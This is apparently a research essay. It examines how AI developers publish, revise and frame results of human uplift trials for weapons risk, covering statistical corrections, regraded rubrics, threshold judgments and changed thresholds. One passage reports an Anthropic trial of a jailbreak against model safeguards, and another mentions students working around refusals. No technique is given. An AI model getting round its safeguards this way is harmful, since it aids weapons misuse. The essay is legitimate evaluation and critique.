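A company could truthfully report either a tripled success rate or one extra success in five. Even the largest gap, 1 of 5 against 3 of 5, gives a P value of about 0.52. Romero-Severson and colleagues report every participant's outcome, so readers can calculate these figures themselves, and they state that the study was too small for statistical significance. The newsletter, published five months before the paper, said without numbers that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

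The published trial is also narrower than the one OpenAI announced. The paper partly explains the change of model. An early version of the study used voice and video, but volunteers found these distracting, and the AI kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The paper does not say whether the team ever tested experts, although Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) had described the coming experiment as a test of experts' abilities. The team may have run out of time or money, or it may have unpublished results. If the partners had registered the study, outsiders could at least ask about a specific missing group.

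### Llama 4 and the nuclear tests

The evidence is weak that Meta ran an uplift trial with novices for Llama 4 and left out the results, although some readers have understood the model card that way. Ho and Berg write that Meta reported tests for chemical, biological and similar risks but gave no detail except that they included red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from the model. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies clause by clause, quotes part of the card's passage on critical risks. The quoted text also describes red teaming and no human trial, but the omitted text might mention one. Readers who think there was such a trial may be confusing Llama 4 with Llama 3, for which Meta ran a trial and reported no significant uplift.

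Anthropic openly withholds all results from its tests for nuclear risks. Because this rule covers reassuring and alarming results alike, it leaves a gap in the published record without biasing it, as long as Anthropic chose the rule before seeing any results and keeps to it. It is unclear whether any of these tests was an uplift trial.

Developers can publish some results from nuclear trials. For Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues gave the sizes of the three groups (45, 44 and 46), reported no material uplift, and added that experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 26% of cases. However, Amazon's nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, and Anthropic's tests may cover something more sensitive.

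### What researchers say in interviews

Published documents can't show how many trials go unpublished, but interviews by Paskov and colleagues give some indication. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 experts, who discussed 16 studies. Nine of the studies were published, four were under review, and three were expected to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

Only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, so most of the 16 studies were probably not run by developers. Only six were about biology, and only seven looked at worst-case misuse. We therefore can't conclude from these studies that developers withhold about one trial in five.

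The team's recruitment also favoured published work. It started from a list of published studies, then asked the people it reached to suggest others. A researcher whose only trial was secret would not be on that list, and colleagues might not know about the trial. The team approached 53 people, and 37 did not take part. Paskov and colleagues tried repeatedly to recruit more people from industry and suspect that company limits on disclosure kept them away. If so, the interviews underrepresent the people most likely to know about unpublished trials. Some of the experts had also run as many as six studies, so the 16 studies discussed did not cover all of the interviewees' own work.

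Even if the 16 studies had been a random sample of all uplift studies, the 95% confidence interval for the unpublished share would run from 4% to 46%. The interviews establish that some finished or ongoing studies will stay private, but they can't show how many of these belong to developers or whether the results influenced the decision not to publish.

### No trial, or no report?

When a system card doesn't mention an uplift trial, outsiders can seldom tell whether the developer ran one.

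The best evidence that a trial did not take place concerns Claude Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's card says that the company's general process includes uplift trials, but that this model was tested only with red teaming, long tasks performed by the model, and checks of its knowledge and skills. A company hiding a trial would be unlikely to draw attention to its absence.

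Few unreported trials are known, because someone has to reveal them. The three private studies in the interviews are examples, although outsiders don't know whose they are. Anthropic's pilot was probably also unreported until September 2025.

Almost everything else is unknown, including whether xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral has ever run a trial, whether Meta ran one on Muse Spark, its flagship in mid-2026, and whether OpenAI has run any on its recent models. The institute found no mention of a randomized uplift trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. It acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a company that tests badly from one that reports badly. It also found no company that mentioned having independent experts verify its internal tests, so outsiders can't assume an auditor would have noticed a missing trial.

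Outsiders can learn little from the lack of a reported trial, because the chance that a company is hiding one depends almost entirely on how likely it was to have run one, which they have to guess. Five companies have reported no trial. Under the earlier disclosure model of developers that want to look safe, if each of the five had a 10% chance of having run a trial, there is a 23% chance that at least one is hiding one. If each had a 50% chance, that figure rises to 82%. This rough calculation treats the companies as independent.

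OpenAI and Meta both published trials when their models gave little measurable help, and neither is known to have published a trial of its own on the far more capable models that followed. By mid-2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, and Meta had concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold. This pattern looks suspicious because a developer that published reassuring trials and withheld alarming ones would leave the same record.

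Results might also be missing because developers stopped running uplift trials, which are slow and expensive. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect a laboratory trial to take weeks to months and consider it impractical to run one for every release. Once a company has decided on other evidence to treat its model as dangerous, a trial that confirms this changes little. A convincing null result might let the company relax its safeguards, but a small trial is unlikely to provide one. This explanation seems at least as likely as concealment, since companies trying to make their models look harmless would probably not have published the conclusion that those models needed stronger safeguards, as both companies did.

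Some results may also be missing through neglect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and interviewed some of the people who make them. Developers often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped people adopt the product or a regulator required it. The review covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact but not biosecurity, so it shows only that the industry often doesn't report results even when they have nothing to do with weapons.

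Public evidence cannot show whether developers withhold trials systematically, with the results regularly influencing which trials they publish. Testing this would require comparing published trials with at least a few that developers kept back, and no such set of withheld results is public. The published results are mixed. They include null results from OpenAI, Meta and Reflection, a null pilot that Anthropic could easily have left out, and substantial uplift reported by Anthropic and Amazon. An industry-wide habit of hiding either alarming results or null ones would not produce that mixture. Individual companies could still be selecting in opposite directions, but most have published only one or two trials, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If null and positive results were equally common, a company that ran two trials and published both would have a 50% chance of reporting two results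 of the same kind.

The public record therefore supports the criticism that developers have reported trials late and incompletely. The clearest examples are Amazon, which did not report effect sizes, and Anthropic, which reported a pilot late. The record does not support the claim that developers systematically withhold results, but so few trials are public that a developer could be doing so undetected.

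## How have reported results been reframed?

A developer that publishes a trial still decides how to analyse, grade and describe it, and each choice can make the same answers look more or less alarming. OpenAI's analysis of its GPT-4 trial drew public criticism on this ground.

### OpenAI's "mild uplift"

In the January 2024 trial, 50 expert biologists and 50 students had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five tasks, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. OpenAI reported that average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. GPT-4 had no clear effect on how inventive the answers were, how long the tasks took or how difficult people found them.

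The students' gains probably understate what GPT-4 could do. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI summed up its results as "at most a mild uplift". No difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

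Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote revealed a significant result for overall accuracy that the statistical correction had hidden. He argued that one test of overall accuracy was enough, because whether a language model makes people more accurate was the obvious question from the start. Marcus described the correction as the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests until a weak result looks significant, because it was unnecessary and made a worrying result look unimportant. He guessed that this was a mistake and not deliberate.

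### How a correction produces a null result

If a model is useless, each test at the usual cut-off of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. OpenAI tested each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes 50 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests to keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less. With 50 tests, P has to be below 0.05/50 = 0.001. A comparison with P = 0.02 is therefore significant without the correction but not with it, even though the scores are the same.

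The correction makes real effects much harder to find. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. With 25 people in each group, the gap between the averages must be at least about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at a cut-off of 0.05, and about 0.9 at a cut-off of 0.001. To have a good chance of reaching the stricter threshold, a model would have to raise scores by more than a full standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the uplift was "at most" mild.

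A correction for multiple comparisons is appropriate when researchers will report an effect if any one of many tests is significant. Finding out which of the five tasks GPT-4 helps with, and on which measure, requires such a correction. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness do because graders score both from the same answer. A single test chosen in advance needs no correction. OpenAI ran 50 tests to find where GPT-4 helped, whereas Marcus wanted to know whether it helped overall.

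Skipping the correction for multiple comparisons is justified only if the main measure was chosen in advance. OpenAI collected five measures and does not mention a dated plan that made total accuracy the main one. Accuracy looks like the natural choice, but it also showed the largest gain among experts, and the correction exists to guard against picking a measure after seeing the results. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

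Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against 1 of the 25 without it, and Marcus concludes that GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed. A gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and Marcus chose this task from five after seeing the figures. Marcus also notes that more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would have raised its results on every task.

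Marcus seems to be right on the main point. The trial is best read as showing that GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat. OpenAI says nearly this in its discussion, where it writes that the model may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats. OpenAI also offered the raw data for download, and it probably would not have published the footnote if it had wanted to hide the effect.

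The headline phrase is harder to defend. If the footnote is reporting that the experts' 0.88-point gain was significant before correction, the standard error of that gain was at most about 0.52, and the 95% confidence interval ended at about 1.9 points or lower. The data may well support an upper limit, then, but OpenAI did not state one. It also admitted that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous, so calling the increase "mild" was a guess.

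In medicine, a strict correction for multiple comparisons protects patients because drug companies hope for a significant result, but in an uplift evaluation it protects the developer, which hopes for a null result. OpenAI used the strict correction even though it warned that standard methods aim to avoid false positives and that false negatives may be far more harmful in safety tests.

### From "not significant" to "no better"

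Press summaries dropped the qualifications in OpenAI's wording. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* said in its headline that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", although the article mentioned that the finding was inconclusive. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised the trial as concluding that a chatbot gave users no edge, but later explained the dispute over the correction and warned against treating the finding as conclusive.

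Developers have also reported a non-significant difference as no difference. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes a trial of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It split 24 novices equally into three groups: one with only internet search, one with a model without safeguards, and one with a safeguarded model plus the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did not differ significantly from the internet group, but Anthropic wrote in a caption that it "performed no better". With eight people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference would have to reach about 16 points to be significant, so the trial could have missed a useful amount of help.

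Anthropic's main conclusion from this trial was that the jailbreak made the model much less capable. The results support this directly, since people with the unrestricted model scored significantly higher than people with the jailbroken one, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The claim that the jailbroken model was no better than the internet is less well supported, because it needed a confidence interval and Anthropic did not give one in the text.

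### Two ratios for Claude Sonnet 3.7

Regrading can change a result without new statistics. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Contractors from Sepal averaged 24% with only the internet and 50% with the model, while Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both pairs of scores give an uplift ratio of about 2.1, which Anthropic published.

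Anthropic described the result more mildly than a doubling might suggest, writing that the model gave novices "some amount of uplift" but that the total was "still limited" because every plan contained errors that would make it fail. The card gave the numbers alongside this description. *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a post on Anthropic's website, repeats "some amount of uplift" and the point about errors but omits the ratio from its account of the trial.

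Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the older model's ratio at 1.53, which reduced the reported gain from 110% to 53%. The only explanation it gives is that the new figure came from an "updated rubric" by Deloitte, the consulting firm that graded the plans. In presenting the new figure, Anthropic does not mention the old one, give the new group averages or describe what changed in the rubric.

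Deloitte probably rescored the February plans, since Anthropic attributes the figure to its previous round of testing. If so, luck in recruiting participants can't explain the change. It must come from the rubric, unless Anthropic also changed which participants it counted.

Changing the rubric can easily have this much effect. Suppose the new version had added 25 points for basic steps that everyone got right. The Sepal averages of 24 and 50 would become 49 and 75, and the ratio would fall from 2.08 to 1.53, even though the model would still add 26 points. There is no evidence that Deloitte did this, but readers can't rule it out without the new averages.

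Restating the old result was good practice in itself. If Deloitte graded the new models with a new rubric, comparing them with a ratio from the old rubric would have misled readers. Claude Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 would have made it look less helpful to novices than its predecessor when compared with the February figure, but it looks slightly more helpful when compared with the restated one, which fits Anthropic's other tests.

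The change in Sonnet 3.7's ratio from 2.1 to 1.53 did not clearly flatter Anthropic. It made the model look safer in retrospect, but Anthropic had released it months before, and both figures were below the 2.8 that the company treated as acceptable. The change also made Opus 4 look like a bigger jump, because its ratio of 2.53 is about 20% higher than 2.1 but 65% higher than 1.53. A bigger jump supports Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 and would have been of little use to a company trying to play down danger. The fault lies in the reporting, because a reader of the May card alone would not learn that there had been a higher figure.

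### A different trial for the next model

After Opus 4, Anthropic replaced its main trial, in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon. In November 2025, it reported a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The earlier trial is not on the lists of tests for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

| Model and date | Task | Participants | Published result |
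|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Acquisition plan, two days | Contractors and Anthropic staff | Ratio about 2.1, later 1.53 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Acquisition plan, up to two days | Contractors | Ratio 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virology protocol, four days | PhD-level experts | Ratio 1.97, 5.8 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virology protocol, three days | PhD-level experts | Score 0.52, 6.6 critical failures |
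| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Creative biology, three days | 20 biologists with PhDs | Ratio about 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Virology protocol and a catastrophe scenario | PhD-level biologists | Scores 0.64 against 0.37, 4.3 critical failures |

Anthropic had good reason to run a harder trial. It already applied the safeguards meant to stop novices, so the open question was whether its models could help people with more skill and resources. It explained that the virology task represented the specialised knowledge needed to work with the most dangerous agents, but not why it had stopped reporting the novice trial. Cost and the earlier decision to apply the safeguards are plausible reasons.

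On the virology task, uplift rose with each model, from a ratio of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The headline figures misleadingly show a fall from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 because Anthropic switched to the virology task between them. Anthropic was right to publish the older models' virology results when it changed the test, and few developers have done as much.

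The comparison is still imperfect because the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two. Anthropic disclosed this and compared each model with a control group that had the same time, but the extra days may not have helped people with and without AI equally.

Small changes of this kind mattered because the reported ratio was 1.97, and Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a control average of about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been 2. No trial of this size can distinguish between those two control averages, so it makes little sense to draw different conclusions about risk from ratios of 1.97 and 2.01.

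In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the reported Opus 4.5 score to 0.61 and its average number of critical failures, errors that would probably make the whole protocol useless, from 5.8 to 5.6. Anthropic gave no reason for the revision. The lower score makes the model look less helpful, but the drop in failures makes it look more helpful. The figures for Opus 4 stayed the same apart from rounding, which suggests that Anthropic did not regrade everything. It may have corrected an error or added participants.

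Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, with a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, but its users had only three days. The text gives neither the control group's average nor the ratio between the two scores, though that ratio is the main result of an uplift trial and should be reported. The earlier trials imply control averages of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. If the three-day control average fell between those, the ratio was between 1.5 and 1.9.

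The same card introduced a second trial, in which 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to devise new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an alarming outcome would require both a statistically significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded, so even a large, significant uplift would not have counted as alarming by itself. Anthropic also reported that experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, which is a real limit on what the model could do.

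For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic kept the virology trial and added one built around a catastrophe scenario. *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of the card, describes the participants as biologists without weapons expertise. Among 33 participants, those using models scored significantly higher than those with only the internet (0.64 against 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7). These scores probably come from the virology trial. If so, whether Mythos Preview appears better or worse than Opus 4.5 depends on which card a reader consults, because the Opus 4.5 figure was revised without explanation, and 0.64 is below the first figure and above the second.

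Section 2 of the same online summary reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for Mythos Preview, the lowest so far, though nobody produced a complete protocol. That average would have met Anthropic's original warning threshold of fewer than 4.5, but the company had lowered the threshold to 1.8 in February, saying this better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory.

Anthropic's summaries of its next models mostly state conclusions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens by concluding that the model does not advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5's uplift to people who could not otherwise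 make such weapons as "limited", while acknowledging some uncertainty. It had used the same word for Sonnet 3.7 about sixteen months earlier, so readers can't tell from the word alone how much had changed.

### How to tell honest revision from selective reporting

The timing of a decision is the most useful evidence. A new rubric is much less suspect if the graders adopted it before anyone saw the group averages. For Sonnet 3.7, Deloitte's dated drafts and a record of when Anthropic first received scores could show which came first. For OpenAI's trial, an analysis plan written before the data came in would show whether the company had always meant to run 50 tests or had considered and dropped a single test of accuracy. Preregistration would make such a plan public.

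It would also help if graders who did not know which group each plan came from scored the same plans under the old and new rubrics. Readers could then see how much of the change came from the rubric. When a developer replaces a trial, it can run the old trial once more on the new model and the new trial on older models. Anthropic did the latter with Opus 4.5. Running the old trial as well would have shown whether the uplift to novices kept rising after Opus 4.

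Bias would be easier to detect in a long series of revisions than in any single one. Honest corrections should sometimes make a model look more dangerous and sometimes less, so corrections that nearly always favoured the developer would be hard to attribute to chance. Only a few revisions are public, and their effects are mixed. Sonnet 3.7's ratio fell. Opus 4.5's score also fell, which makes the model look less dangerous, but so did its number of failures, which makes it look more dangerous. Outsiders can't see revisions that a developer considered and rejected.

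Anthropic already handles some corrections well. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 begins with a dated list of changes, including a correction to wrong figures in a coding test and a note of where the right ones had first appeared. The Opus 4.6 card has a similar list, which records that a score on a benchmark of questions with images went from 70.7% to 70.6%. Neither the fall from 2.1 to 1.53 nor the one from 0.668 to 0.61 received a comparable note, although both matter far more. (Both appeared in the card for a later model, where no list of corrections would normally cover them.)

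Anthropic has good reason to keep a detailed weapons rubric private, but Ho and Berg doubt that the hazards of publishing such details fully explain why developers disclose so little about their biological tests. Anthropic had already published the February averages for Sonnet 3.7 under the old rubric. Publishing the same participants' averages under the new rubric would show whether the model's users scored lower or the control group scored higher.

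## What is lost when a system card gives only a threshold judgment?

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports both the scores from an uplift trial and the decisions that followed, so readers can see what a threshold judgment alone would have left out.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards.

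| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The card also gives two limits. According to Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The upper limit could not be reached because the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score for everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. Only the lower limit mattered in practice, and the Opus 4 group fell seven points short of the 70% average needed to reach it.

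Whether seven points is a comfortable margin depends on the precision of the averages, and the card does not explain what "±" means. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error. Under the first reading, with nine people per group, each average has a standard error of 13/√9 = 4.33 points. The standard error of the log ratio for Opus 4 is then approximately

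√[(4.33/25)² + (4.33/63)²] = 0.187

The ratio of the rounded averages is 2.52, so the 95% interval runs from 2.52/e^(1.96 × 0.187) to 2.52 × e^(1.96 × 0.187), or about 1.7 to 3.6. The other readings give wider intervals.

| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
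| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last row is the least plausible. A standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of 39, and with an average of 25, nearly everyone would have had to score close to 0 or 100. Elsewhere the card reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of dangerous requests. That "±" can't be a standard deviation, because the standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome at that rate would be about 12 points. If Anthropic used the same convention in the trial, the middle row is probably right.

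All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for stricter safeguards, but the trial alone supports that conclusion only if "±" means the standard deviation. The company had other evidence, including tests by Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor. It also disclosed that the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

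A ratio of 2.53 was technically within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them. When it did, Anthropic explained that its policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Under a rule like this, a small trial works against a developer that wants lighter safeguards, because a wide interval rules out very little. A small trial helps that developer under policies that require statistically significant uplift before a model counts as dangerous.

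Anthropic could truthfully have summarized this trial by writing either that uplift stayed within the acceptable range or that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. Someone who read only the first statement would have come away with a very different idea of the model than someone who read only the second.

### How much "not crossed" tells a reader

Suppose a developer reports only that its uplift ratio was below 2.8, and the log ratio has a standard error of 0.35, as in the earlier examples. If the true ratio is 2, the cut-off is (ln 2.8 − ln 2)/0.35 = 0.96 standard errors above the truth, and about 83% of trials will give an estimate below it. If the true ratio is 3, about 42% will. The report is about twice as likely if the true ratio is 2 as if it is 3, so a reader who began with even odds between the two should now assign a probability of about 66% to the lower one.

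That is some evidence, but the measured ratio would usually provide more. A result of 1.5 should raise the same reader's confidence in the lower ratio to 84%. A result of 2.7 should instead reduce it to 42%, making the higher ratio more likely. Any result between about 2.45 and 2.8 favours a true ratio of 3 over a true ratio of 2, even though the developer could report it as "not crossed". The published ratio for Opus 4 was in that range.

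How much readers can learn from the sentence also depends on the size of the trial. With a quarter as many participants, "below 2.8" would be only about 1.5 times as likely under a true ratio of 2 as under a ratio of 3. With four times as many, it would be 2.8 times as likely. If a card leaves out the number of participants, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

Statisticians call a result like this a censored observation: they know that it lies below some value but not where. Anyone combining several trials in a meta-analysis has to handle it differently from a number. A trial with a measured log ratio y and standard error σ contributes

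φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ

to the likelihood of a true log ratio μ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A trial known only to fall below the cut-off c contributes the whole area under the curve up to that point:

Φ((c − μ)/σ)

The analyst multiplies the contributions and finds the value of μ that makes the product largest. Suppose three trials measure the same true ratio, each with a standard error of 0.35. Two developers report ratios of 2 and 3, and the third reports only "below 2.8".

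| Treatment of the third trial | Combined ratio |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2.45 |
| Count it as no uplift (a ratio of 1) | 1.82 |
| Count it as exactly 2.8 | 2.56 |
| Treat it as censored | 2.26 |

With full reporting, the combined ratio would have been 2.08 if the third developer had measured 1.5, and 2.53 if it had measured 2.7. The censored estimate is a reasonable compromise, but the threshold judgment provides only about half as much information here as the number would. If the true ratio is 1.3, it provides less than a tenth as much, because almost every trial would fall below 2.8 and learning that one did adds little.

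Even this assumes that the analyst knows the cut-off and the size of the trial, and that the measured ratio alone determined the judgment. The last assumption fails for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the safeguards even though the ratio was below the cut-off. When a developer bases its judgment on a mixture of trials, expert opinion and automated tests, the analyst cannot calculate the trial's result from it. The judgment is still more useful than no report if it reveals that a trial took place.

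### When a developer "treats" a model as dangerous

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the model's CB-1 status in three ways. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later, it writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

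These statements lead to the same safeguards, but they are different claims about the model. Someone who read only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding. When Anthropic released Opus 4, a commenter on Obsolete's post was already asking how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had.

Other developers' judgments also differ in what they claim. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, which commits the company to a response but doesn't necessarily claim that it measured that level of danger. Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold sounds more like a finding. Each company also defines its own thresholds, so a reader can't rank the two models from these statements.

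It is sensible to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear, since the alternative is to wait for proof while people use it. But doing so gives the developer less reason to find out how dangerous the model is. In its September card, Anthropic says it may discuss a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

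In May 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Opus 4.8. It argued that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had judged not to cross the novel-weapons threshold. If that earlier judgment was wrong, the one on Opus 4.8 may be wrong too. The published scores from the automated tests show that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on parts of two tests. Readers can examine Anthropic's explanations for these exceptions only because it published the scores. It attributed one exception mainly to a grading script wrongly penalising Mythos Preview.

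### The threshold that changed

A threshold judgment alone is even harder to interpret when the threshold changes. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for human expertise whose scarcity is now a barrier. To meet it, a model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do work that otherwise requires one of a few world-leading specialists.

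Saving such a team a year of work would plausibly count as significant help, but it would not replace the specialist, so the new threshold is harder to cross in that respect. But the new threshold requires less potential damage, which makes it easier to cross. It includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required weapons with the potential for far more damage.

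In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It argues that its reasons for judging past models to be below the old threshold also put them below the new one. Even if that is right, the two thresholds might give different judgments for more capable models. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) writes that the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, and lists this separately from minor changes in terminology.

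In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. This sounds a lot like significant help. Anthropic's August risk report similarly found that the company's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because that also depended on the scale of the damage.

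In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He no longer takes threshold policies literally. He expects a developer to change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but stays below. He thinks loosening a rule should require much stronger justification than it does, particularly when a decision is pending.

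The second prediction fits what Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for extending existing protections to a wider range of uses once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold. The company had already added filters for advanced biology research to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, despite judging that the model had not crossed the threshold. The new wording therefore probably made little difference to what ordinary users could get from Fable 5.

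The threshold judgment could matter more for theft. Anthropic thought that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. For models over the threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers make a strong argument that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, though Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation alone. Still, if Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, it would have had a harder time explaining why it could not yet make that argument.

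Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to get Mythos 5 under it, and publishing both versions side by side suggests the company wasn't trying to hide the change. But someone who read only its judgments would see "not crossed" before and after May 2026 and might assume the words meant the same thing both times. With the measured effects, outsiders could apply the old threshold to the new models themselves.

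### The evidence behind the Mythos judgments

The June card describes in some detail how Anthropic tested Mythos 5 but reports the results of its uplift trials mostly in words. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic writes that the model provided "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores or interval. It is unclear whether "significant" means statistically significant or just large. With groups this small, a standard two-sided rank test would find a significant benefit only if the people with the model outscored those without it in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings. In another trial, five teams of three people reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and Anthropic mentions no control group.

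The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless plant biology exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

This suggests that the model may have closed the gap between generalists and specialists, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they might occasionally do so even if specialists still had an advantage. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show how large the gap was to begin with.

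Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with three generalist teams and two specialist teams. The specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of work apart. With so few teams, this reversal seems more likely to be chance than a sign that the newer model substitutes less well for expertise.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it 0. If the first two did give it 3, the average is 2 and the median is 3, and a different third expert could have raised the average by a point. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert, which supports Anthropic's judgment that it did not cross the novel-weapons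 threshold.

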